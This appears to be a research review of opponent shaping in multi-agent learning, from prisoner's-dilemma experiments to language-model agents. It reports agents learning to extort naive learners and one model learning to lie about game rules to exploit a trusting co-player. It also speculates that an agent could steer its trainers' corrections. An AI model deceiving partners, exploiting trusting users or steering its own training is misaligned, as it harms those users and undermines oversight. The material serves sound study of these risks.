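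Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiment. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to keep up and did worse than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least −2.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. But Lu and colleagues optimized M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each pairing. Only the version that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects policies, exploited LOLA. The version that used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm cooperated with LOLA almost equally, with scores of −1.03 and −1.02. Against the naive learner, the genetic version exploited its opponent less than the other version did,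 and the learner got −1.69, which is better than the −1.98 it would get against another naive learner. So shaping can help or harm the agent being shaped, depending on how thoroughly the shaper exploits it.

Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 against each other, mostly by playing something close to tit for tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. They used this schedule because training learning-aware agents together from the start was unstable.

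### How extortion turns into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain in three steps why that schedule works. They use the LOLA payoffs with 2 points added to each, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

First, learning-aware agents extort naive learners. Even agents that start out always defecting find that they gain by rewarding a learner's cooperation. Their final policies closely matched Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random policies did not.

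Second, two such agents move from extortion to cooperation when they train against each other. If two extortioners with the worked example's factor of 3 meet, each one's gain must be three times the other's, so neither can gain anything and both get 1. But either could get 1.91 by giving in, so each has a reason to become more cooperative. In the experiment, both agents did so until they were cooperating fully.

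Third, both effects occur in groups that mix naive learners with learning-aware agents. Playing against naive learners moves the learning-aware agents from mutual defection towards extortion, and playing against one another moves them from extortion towards cooperation. Over 32 runs, learning-aware agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate with one another, whereas those in groups without naive learners kept defecting. Without naive learners to exploit, they never saw a co-player learn in response to their behaviour, so they had no evidence that rewarding cooperation would benefit them.

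The same account explains LOLA's successes and failures. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If it simulates only a few updates, the simulated learner stays close to the real co-player, and the agent is under both pressures. If it simulates 20, the simulated learner moves away from the real co-player, and only the pressure to extort remains. As predicted, pairs of LOLA agents got low rewards with 20 simulated updates. To check whether these agents were extorting or simply defecting, Meulemans and colleagues froze one of the policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner. Adding an ordinary gradient term, based on the co-player's current policy, improved the LOLA agents' rewards against each other.

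These tests relied on exact calculations that are possible only in simple games. For more realistic cases, Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, which trains a neural network that can remember many episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a naive learner played 16 games in parallel and then made one update based on all of them. A single action therefore had little effect on the update, but the update affected all 16 of the next games. COALA-PG's main advance is that it weights these later effects correctly. The M-FOS rule gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to the later ones, so the benefits of shaping have too little influence on training.

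In the main experiment, three quarters of the co-players were naive learners, and the agents were not told which kind they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG inferred this from their co-players' behaviour, cooperating with one another and extorting the naive learners. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation from M-FOS, but in an easier setting with simple policies and exact rewards. The COALA-PG results come from only five runs.

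The pattern was similar in a game where two agents harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Agents can also zap each other, which freezes the victim for a few turns. COALA-PG agents got naive co-players to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive agents still earned more than they did with agents trained by the rival methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

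Later work has simplified the approach. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without explicitly modeling how the co-player learns. Researchers have used a related method, Advantage Alignment, with language models.

Modelling one another can also make cooperation fragile. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that infer each other's intentions in games where actions sometimes go wrong. When such an agent plays against tit for tat, an accidental defection disrupts play only temporarily. But when both agents infer intentions, one agent's retaliation changes the other's beliefs about that agent, and the pair can spiral from cooperation into hostility. This can happen even when the inferences are accurate, because the agents really are retaliating.

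### Exploiting those who merely adapt

Training against other learners gives agents different properties, but it doesn't teach them to exploit. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when all co-players are naive and have fixed learning rules, shaping them is formally a single-agent problem. An agent trained alone could therefore learn extortion if its reward depended on how others adapted over time. When the training also included equals, agents learned to cooperate with them but still extorted naive learners.

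This counts against ozb's proposal, which relies on agents treating the weak as they would like the strong to treat them. The COALA-PG agents met both equals and weaker learners and learned to treat them differently. The experiment is only a partial test, because ozb's agents would also meet stronger agents and these never did. But it shows that an agent's fairness to its equals is poor evidence of how it will treat people.

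People can be the players who merely adapt to another's strategy. In the laboratory games described in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against a computer. When the games were long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer, extortion earned the computer more than a generous strategy did. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The experiments show that people can be extorted, but the computer's strategies were fixed, so they don't show that a learning-aware agent would discover how to do it. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could one day shape recommendation systems, trading models and any other system that learns from real-world data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which uses M-FOS as a case study, notes that the method needs no access to its opponents'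 learning rules. An attacker could therefore use such a method on a system it can observe only from outside.

Extortion may be less successful among agents that can adapt in turn. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that extortioners' advantage is short-lived, because opposing strategies evolve to counter it. But a single customer may have little influence on how a widely used AI system develops. Refusing the system's terms would then be unlikely to change them, just as refusing to give in to Press and Dyson's extortioner does not change its strategy once that strategy is fixed.

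Extortion needs no deception, because the co-player's best reply is to give in even if the extortioner announces its strategy. M-FOS comes closer to deception, because it first rewards cooperation and then takes advantage of it. Under the definition Ward and colleagues use, the victim must hold a false belief and would have acted differently without it. A naive learner treats its co-player's current policy as permanent, but it has no way to use a warning that the policy will change, so it is unclear whether the learner counts as deceived. A person who trusted the agent because it had been fair earlier clearly could be deceived.

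The trainer may also be a naive learner, since developers who see bad behaviour, adjust the reward and train again are responding to the agent's current policy. An agent could learn to steer those adjustments if its reward covered several rounds of correction. None of these experiments included a trainer as a player, and ordinary training that scores each episode separately does not directly reward such steering. Confining each agent's reward to a single episode would therefore remove much of the incentive to steer the trainer. It would protect users less, because they can change their behaviour within one long conversation or negotiation.

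## Agents trained against a varied pool of partners

COALA-PG produced cooperation only in groups that included naive learners, whose weights changed while the learning-aware agents observed them. In February 2026 Weis and colleagues, a Google team that includes several of COALA-PG's developers, dropped this arrangement. They trained ordinary agents against many different co-players without telling an agent which one it was facing. The learning agents learned to cooperate with one another, but not with every co-player.

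### The game and the pool

The game is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

A learner plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the LOLA experiment, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told what sort of co-player it has, so it has to infer this from the earlier moves in the current game, all of which it can use.

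Training against this pool doesn't teach agents to cooperate, because always defecting earns more than always cooperating against most of the strategies in it. If the co-player behaves the same way towards both, a player that always cooperates earns 1 point a round less than one that always defects. Each extra round in which the co-player cooperates adds 2 points. Over a long game, always cooperating therefore earns more only if it raises the co-player's cooperation rate by at least 50 percentage points compared with always defecting. Only about 7 per cent of randomly drawn strategies respond that strongly.

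### Predictive Policy Improvement

Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard algorithm in which the agent's network chooses moves and estimates how much reward is still to come. When a move turns out better than the estimate, training makes that move more likely in similar situations. A2C has no explicit model of the co-player.

The second method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. Its core is a sequence model, a network that learns to predict the next item in the record of a game, much as a language model predicts the next word. The items include the agent's own moves as well as the co-player's moves and the rewards. The model first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose a move, the agent then does the following:

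1. It takes the model's prediction of its own next move. Call the predicted probability of move *a*, given the game so far *x*, p(a|x).
2. For each possible move, it uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the total reward, Q̂(x, a).
3. It shifts the prediction towards the more valuable move:

π(a|x) = p(a|x) · exp(β Q̂(x, a)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets the strength of the shift. Suppose the model gives cooperation and defection equal chances, and the simulated return is 10 points after cooperating and 5 after defecting. With β at 0.01, the value used throughout, the chance of cooperating rises from 50 per cent to about 51.

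The step is deliberately small, to keep the agent close to behaviour the model has been trained on, where its simulations are more reliable. The formula is the exact solution to a trade-off between higher estimated reward and a penalty for departing from the prediction, and a low β makes that penalty heavy. After 20,000 games, the researchers retrain the network from scratch on all the games so far. The model's predictions then include the shifted behaviour, and the next shift starts from those predictions. The researchers repeat this for 30 phases.

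A PPI agent therefore models its co-player's actions. If the co-player has been retaliating, the model predicts retaliation after a simulated defection, which lowers the estimated value of defecting. The model covers one game at a time, so it does not predict how the co-player's weights will change between games.

### Two ways to lose cooperation

In ten runs with different random seeds, learners using either method converged on cooperation with each other. Weis and colleagues then made two changes to the training, each of which led learners using either method to defect against each other.

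In the first, the agent received a label at the start of every game. The label listed the strategy's full set of probabilities if the partner played a fixed strategy, and was a row of zeros if the partner was another learner. In the second, there were no fixed strategies, and each learner trained only with one other learner.

Their explanation is that both changes remove the need for in-context learning, which means adapting to new information within a game without changing the network's weights. The agent has little variety to adapt to without the fixed strategies, and labels let it look up the right reply instead of discovering it. The zeros probably make this worse by letting the network learn one rule for fixed strategies and a separate one, constant defection, for learners.

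The second test is harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C. When the researchers removed the pool, they also replaced PPI's initial training data with games of purely random moves, so either change could have caused the collapse. A2C has no such initial training and collapsed anyway, which is better evidence that the pool itself matters.

### From adapting to extorting to cooperating

A habit of adapting may lead to cooperation through the same three steps that Meulemans and colleagues described for learning-aware agents, except that adaptation within a game replaces a naive learner's weight updates. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately.

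A PPI agent was first trained against fixed strategies only. This is effectively single-agent training, since nothing else in the environment learns. The agent identified the strategy it faced and moved to the best response during the game.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 points a round, more than its victim but less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. An A2C extorter facing an A2C victim earned about 1.25. Its play was irregular, and the researchers suspect it had found a complicated weakness in that particular opponent.

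Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more as a game went on, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. Pairs of PPI agents ended up cooperating. Pairs of A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into mutual defection.

However, A2C was reliable in the mixed pool, so the fixed strategies may do more than start the process. They keep rewarding adaptation throughout training, and an agent that keeps adapting can still be pressured. Behavior recorded partway through the mixed-pool runs fits this account. Learners began their games by trying to extort each other and cooperated more later on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit for tat.

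### What the theorems guarantee

Unlike ordinary prediction, PPI has a feedback loop in which an agent's predictions shape its moves, the moves produce new games, and those games train the next predictions. Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium as a point where no agent's model could predict the resulting games better. They prove that one exists if agents may randomize over networks. They also prove that a local version exists, in which no small adjustment to a network would improve its predictions. Both proofs assume that the set of possible networks is bounded and that behaviour varies smoothly with the weights.

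They also show that if the predictions are perfect, the result is consistent with a "subjective embedded equilibrium", a concept from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally according to its own model, which is right about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about moves the agent never tries.

That last allowance makes the guarantee weak. The PPI formula multiplies a predicted probability, so a move with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero however good it might be. Constant mutual defection therefore qualifies as an equilibrium, as does cooperating forever with a constant defector, provided that the cooperator's model predicts nothing better from defecting. The theorems do not favour cooperation over either outcome or show that training converges, so the case for cooperation rests on the experiments.

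### When knowing the co-player hurts

Labelling gave agents more information about their co-player and removed cooperation altogether. This result counts against the hope that AI agents will behave better once they can identify one another.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found a similar effect in a different setting. Their 32 learners chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma after seeing the candidates' recent moves. When agents saw only the last move, also showing them the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent of interactions. When they saw five or ten moves, mutual cooperation stayed above 50 per cent, and identity no longer made a significant difference.

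Son and colleagues explain this by how much each type of agent has to learn. A defector needs to recognize only one victim that it can keep choosing, while a cooperator, which many agents choose, has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. This explanation does not fit Weis and colleagues' agents, which did not choose their partners and could draw on the whole history of the game. The worry is harder to dismiss when two different mechanisms produce the same result, but the mechanisms also suggest different remedies, since a longer record of behaviour helped in only one case.

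Transparency can also encourage cooperation. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studied pairs of LOLA agents that could see each other's policies in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents were almost certain to cooperate when they gave enough weight to each other's learning, and they always defected when they gave it very little. The labels in the mixed-pool experiment described fixed strategies completely, but they identified the co-players that mattered most, the other learners, only as learners. An agent that could read the other learner's policy might have had a reason to cooperate.

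The experiment suggests that giving agents identity labels during training is risky. It is not an argument against identifying AI agents in general, because the result would not apply if developers and regulators kept records of which agent did what without showing them to the agents. A further experiment could easily test whether agents that learned without labels would keep cooperating once they had them.

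### What kind of variety helps

An agent can have more partners without having more varied ones. In another of Son and colleagues' experiments, agents met randomly assigned neighbours in a network, and those with more neighbours defected more. An agent whose partner changes from round to round gains less from building a relationship with any one partner. In the mixed pool, the co-player changes only between games, so an agent has 100 rounds to reward or punish it.

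There is better evidence that training with varied partners makes agents pay attention to which partner they have. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a cooking game with partners that were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The agents were not explicitly trained to model their partners, but the researchers could infer a partner's speed from the agent's internal state. They could do this much less accurately when the agent could not influence which job its partner did. This supports the first step of the account in a richer game, but the players shared a single reward, so extortion could not arise.

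The most closely related later work on social dilemmas is *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026), in which Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a network to act as an agent's learning rule. The agent spent 40 per cent of its training with copies of itself, 40 per cent with naive learners and the rest with agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, it got naive learners to cooperate in 93 per cent of rounds by the end, while it cooperated in 16 per cent. Copies cooperated with each other in 93 per cent of rounds overall.

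Despite the similar pattern, this is not a replication, because Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both rewards when copies played each other. That removed the dilemma from the games where cooperation appeared. Their results in the game of chicken are more relevant. The two rival methods trained only against naive learners, one of them M-FOS, scored lowest when they played copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues think these methods had mainly learned to exploit their opponents.

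### From two actions to language models

Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, could produce cooperation in the same way. Such models already learn in context and train on very diverse data. Alexander Meulemans, one of the team, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, which is common in training language models. The co-players could differ in their prompts, fine-tuning or policies. (The article describes the trained agents as language models. They were in fact small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units.)

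The suggestion is plausible, but a two-action game supports it only weakly. In such a game, drawing five random numbers is enough to sample from all the strategies that look back one round. Nobody has a comparable way to sample the strategies available in a negotiation, and a pool that looks varied may leave large gaps. Varied partners may also not be enough on their own. In a cooperative foraging task, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that agents trained with earlier methods in one environment failed when the goals moved, even with familiar partners.

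Language models would also receive more information than a list of moves. Writing style, names and instructions can all reveal who the co-player is, so they could act like the labels that destroyed cooperation. A capable model might also notice that the game has a last round and reason backwards from it to constant defection. Weis and colleagues relied on their small networks treating 100 rounds as an endless game.

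Language models can cooperate even before they are trained against a varied pool of partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired existing models without further training. When they answered without reasoning step by step, any two models with at least 32 billion parameters cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma every time. Pairing one of them with an 8-billion-parameter model that tended to defect led to mutual defection, so the larger models do respond to their partners, as the mixed-pool account requires. But because they already cooperated with each other, an experiment that found cooperation after mixed-pool training would need to show what the pool had added.

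### Partners who do not push back

If the method did work on language models, it would produce agents that cooperate with partners able to put pressure on them. This falls short of alignment, because the best response to a partner with a fixed strategy of always cooperating is to defect every time, and a trusting user could look much like such a partner to the agent.

As with the COALA-PG agents, cooperation among learners is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would treat people. Likewise, a developer who tests an agent only with scripted partners would learn little about how it treats other learners. A developer could make either mistake even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

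The incentive to mislead is more direct between agents. A learner that judges its co-player by its moves will cooperate with one that appears to retaliate, so an agent benefits from appearing to do so. An agent that pretended to retaliate to win cooperation would be deceiving its co-player under Ward and colleagues' definition. The extorters exploited their victims' adaptation, but the experiments did not test whether this relied on the victims having false beliefs.

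Developers could instead penalize exploitation directly. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) uses three pools of co-players. The first supplies the ordinary reward, the second contains adversaries that show how easily the agent can be exploited, and the third contains cooperative partners that expose greedy behaviour by the agent. Training subtracts penalties measured with the second and third pools from the reward. This gives the agent a reason to treat a trusting partner well even if that partner never retaliates, but the developers must again specify the behaviour they want.

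## Language models trained in social dilemmas

Language models often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma before anyone trains them to play it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that models stopped cooperating after further reinforcement learning that rewarded each model only for its own payoff. A form of opponent shaping produced cooperation in most runs, but it needs information that rival developers would be unlikely to share.

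### The three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Because the models' training data probably includes discussions of this game, the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. The players state how many of each item they want. If they ask for more than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to the demands, so two players who both demand all ten hats get five each. Their combined score is highest when each player leaves the items that the other values more.

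Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth more to the player whose hand wins. Each player sends one message, then both state their demands. Both players see each other's hands and demands before the next round. Over many rounds, both do best if the player with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, but neither can tell who that is without a truthful message from the other.

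The table shows average points per round if a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, the same values that items have in Split No-Comm.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, takes coins only with the winning hand | Same | 50 | 50 |
| Honest, always demands everything | Cooperates as above | 52.5 | 25 |
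| Always claims the winning hand and demands everything | Believes the claim and cooperates | 55 | 0 |
| Always demands everything | Same | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Demanding everything gains a player only 2.5 points, while a cooperative partner loses 25. A successful lie gains the player another 2.5, and the partner loses the remaining 25. Mild threats should therefore be enough to sustain cooperation. A player who lies with the losing hand gains 10 points at once but, under grim trigger, loses 22.5 in every later round. A one-in-three chance of another round would therefore deter even this lie, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires a chance of one half.

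### How ordinary training removes cooperation

Piche and colleagues used a multi-agent version of GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with four to eight billion parameters, against copies of themselves.

With ordinary training, every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models played badly at first and then became greedy without learning to cooperate.

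In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to demand all of every item, including those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all ten coins. Because each agent made this demand whatever it heard, lying would have led to the same payoff as honesty. The honesty therefore probably came from the models' earlier training.

### Lying to a model that listens

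Lying became useful to the agent when its co-player acted on what the agent said. Piche and colleagues used the same algorithm to train an agent in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, set to low reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B's weights stayed fixed, so this was in effect single-agent training. The agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in about 50 training steps, in an experiment with three random seeds. Each run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, the agent began exploiting its co-player after about 150 steps.

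In some of the recorded conversations, an agent misstated the rules of rock, paper, scissors so that its losing hand appeared to win, then demanded the coins. Both OpenAI models accepted such claims, although they could have checked them against the game's well-known rules. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic but did not consider whether its partner might be lying. More reasoning effort might have helped.

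The victim acted as though a false statement were true, as Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires. The definition also requires the agent to intend this effect and not to believe its own claim. Training reinforced the claim because the claim changed the victim's demand, which suggests something close to intention. To test for belief, researchers would have to compare what the agent says and does when it has a winning hand and when it has a losing one. The conversations are examples, so they don't show how much of the profit came from lying and how much from greed.

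The agents that trained with other learners became greedy but stayed honest about their hands, while an agent trained against a fixed, trusting model learned to mislead it. This is the opposite of what people commonly worry multi-agent training will do.

### Advantage Alignment

To obtain cooperation, Piche and colleagues adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an agent's actions more likely when they have a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment also considers the co-player's advantage, for the following reasons:

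1. The co-player is assumed to choose actions more often the more valuable they are to it. Its probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return and β sets how strongly it responds.
2. That return depends partly on how the agent responds later.
3. If the co-player has just done something good for the agent, the agent should therefore do something good in return, which makes the co-player's action more valuable and so more likely. If the co-player did something bad, the agent should make that action less valuable.

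The method puts this into practice by replacing the agent's own advantage in the training update with a modified one:

A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage at the current step, which is all that ordinary training uses.
- The sum adds up the agent's earlier advantages. The discount γ is below 1, so recent steps count for more. A positive sum means that the game has been going well for the agent.
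- A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage at the current step, which is positive if this step is good for the co-player.
- The γ in front of the sum discounts the agent's response because it comes after the action it rewards or punishes.
- In training, β is a setting that controls the strength of the added term. At zero, the method becomes ordinary training.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, the agent's own advantage is 0.5, and its only earlier advantage, from the previous step, was 2. The sum is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the current action gives the co-player an advantage of 1, the added term is 1 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 1 = 1.62, and the total is 2.12. If the earlier advantage was −2 instead, the added term is −1.62 and the total is −1.12. The table also shows both cases for an action that harms the co-player.

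| Agent's earlier advantage | Co-player's current advantage | Modified advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 + 1.62 = 2.12 | Helping becomes more likely |
| −2 | 1 | 0.5 − 1.62 = −1.12 | Helping becomes less likely |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 − 1.62 = −1.12 | Harming becomes less likely |
| −2 | −1 | 0.5 + 1.62 = 2.12 | Harming becomes more likely |

The added term can outweigh the agent's immediate interest. If helping had an advantage of −0.5 for the agent, the total after good treatment would still be 1.12, so training would reinforce helping. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, much as in tit for tat.

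Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's update has a similar form to Advantage Alignment's. But Advantage Alignment does not need LOLA's second derivatives, which makes it practical for language models.

They also proved that the added term has no effect once the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore does not disrupt cooperation that is already an equilibrium, but it also does not push agents away from constant mutual defection, so what happens earlier in training matters. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the method tends to find cooperative outcomes. Early in training, the network that estimates future rewards lags behind the agents' improvement, so their advantages are positive on average. The sum of past advantages then tends to be positive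 too, and training favours actions that help others. This bias fades as the estimates catch up.

### Comparing games and keeping old opponents

That explanation cannot account for the language-model results, because Piche and colleagues don't use a network to estimate future rewards. Such networks have often made language-model training unstable. The usual alternative is to sample several answers to one prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average. But in a long game, each prompt contains the full history of play, so sampling many continuations at every step would take a lot of computation.

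Instead, they play several complete games from the same random seed, which fixes the hands or item values. An agent's advantage at a given step is its return from that step onwards, minus the average return from the same step in the other games. If an agent's returns in four games are 30, 20, 20 and 10, its advantage in the best game is 30 − 16.7 = 13.3. The advantages across such a group always sum to zero, so they cannot be the source of the early bias towards cooperation. The models' initial habits may have helped instead, although the experiments do not isolate their effect.

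The comparison is rough because the games have different histories after the first round. An agent in a game that has turned hostile will tend to have negative advantages whatever it does next. This may be useful for Advantage Alignment, because the sum of past advantages then reflects how well that game is going compared with others.

The second adaptation is a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. An agent that plays only with its latest version may forget how to deal with older strategies, so in half the games the co-player comes from the buffer. The researchers train only small add-on sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, so storing many versions takes little space.

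With the buffer kept but β set to zero, the agents did not learn to cooperate in any of three runs. The buffer resembles the mixed pool that Weis and colleagues used, but it holds earlier versions of one agent, which vary much less than the randomly drawn strategies in that pool. The result therefore does not rule out that a varied enough pool could produce cooperation without opponent shaping.

### Cooperation that is hard to exploit

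In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator. They also learned to play tit for tat, so a constant defector can exploit them only in the first round. Over ten rounds, that gives them an average of 0.9 points, instead of the 1 point they would get by always defecting.

In Split No-Comm, the agents achieved about 86 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Under the game's rules, two players who always demand everything would get about 65 per cent, so the agents achieved roughly 60 per cent of the possible improvement over that result. Their payoff fell only slightly when they faced such a player.

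In Trust-and-Split, they earned high payoffs with each other and with cooperative agents, and almost always defected against greedy ones. In one game, a player called Bob demanded all ten coins with the losing hand. In the next round, the trained agent did the same to Bob. Once Bob gave up the coins again, the agent went back to cooperating.

Piche and colleagues then tried to exploit the trained agents as they had exploited GPT-OSS-120B. They fixed each agent's policy and trained a new agent against it with ordinary GRPO. The new agent learned to cooperate, because greed provoked retaliation and earned it less. This is strong evidence of robustness, since the new agent could search for weaknesses in the policy it faced. But the test used only the agents from the six of eight runs that had learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split. The other two had settled into constant greed.

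The failures came partly from unstable training, in which the models' language deteriorated until they stopped following the required format. The results also depend on β, the strength of the added term. If β is too small, agents become greedy, and if it is too large, they can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. The researchers used a different β for each game.

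### Why not reward the total?

A simpler way to produce cooperation is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned the maximum payoff when they played each other. But they kept cooperating with greedy agents, which took the maximum. Duque and colleagues had found the same weakness in small networks that negotiated over items.

The payoffs explain why such agents don't retaliate. In the Trust-and-Split example above, a cooperator and an honest but greedy player earn 77.5 points together, while two greedy players earn 55. An agent rewarded only for the total should therefore keep cooperating with a greedy player, but it would serve a user badly if sent to negotiate for them.

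Summed rewards may also work less well in larger groups, because it is harder for each agent to learn how its own actions affected the total. In Duque and colleagues' simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, agents trained on summed rewards no longer found the best joint outcome when there were more than two companies and two investors. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment still did well in larger groups.

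However, Advantage Alignment's training update uses the co-player's advantages, which the researchers calculate from the co-player's rewards. This is easy when one developer trains both agents, but competing firms would have to share information about their agents' goals. After training, an agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

*Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a forum post, adds that an agent could estimate a co-player's advantages from its rewards, but that this may fail if the co-player is much more capable or has information the agent lacks. Cooperation learned among copies may therefore be a poor guide to how unequal agents would interact.

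### Are the messages honest?

Piche and colleagues do not measure whether Advantage Alignment agents' messages are true, but indirect evidence suggests they were usually informative. In six of the eight runs, the agents learned to demand nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and almost none when they had the losing one. They could hardly have done this without learning something about each other's hands from the messages.

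But this doesn't show that the agents are honest with everyone. An agent that has learned to punish a greedy partner might also start lying to it, because a successful lie harms the partner more than greed alone. When the researchers wrote instructions for a model to play tit for tat in this game, they did define lying as defection. One could test this by counting the false statements about hands and rules that the trained agents make, separately for cooperative and greedy co-players. It would also help to keep the hands hidden after each round, since agents that expect their lies to be exposed have a reason to be truthful that they may lack elsewhere.

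The games also do not include anyone who loses when the players cooperate, as customers lose when pricing agents collude, so these experiments provide no evidence about honesty towards outsiders.

### Steering another model's learning

Opponent shaping can also be one-sided. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used ShapeLLM, a method based on M-FOS, to train one language model to steer another's learning. Both players were copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and produced a single token for each move. One, a naive learner, updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and was trained to maximize its reward over all five. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, which gave it information about how the learner was changing.

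The games included chicken and a prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 4 instead of 5. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ. In the stag hunt, players get 4 points each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 points instead of 3. The table shows average points per round after training.

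| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got almost 4 points, the score for defecting against a cooperator in every round. The learner would have done ten times better by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. This goes beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, in which cooperation remains the victim's best reply.

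In a control experiment, one of two naive learners received a count of the outcomes within each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still got 1 point a round. The extra information was therefore not enough on its own, and the shaper also had to observe how the learner changed from one episode to the next and respond to those changes.

Shaping raised both payoffs when the shaper's best outcome was also good for the learner. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for hare, but the shaper led the learner to stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's reward to get cooperation. They also tried rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated and the learner defected. Whether shaping leads to cooperation therefore depends on what the shaper is rewarded for.

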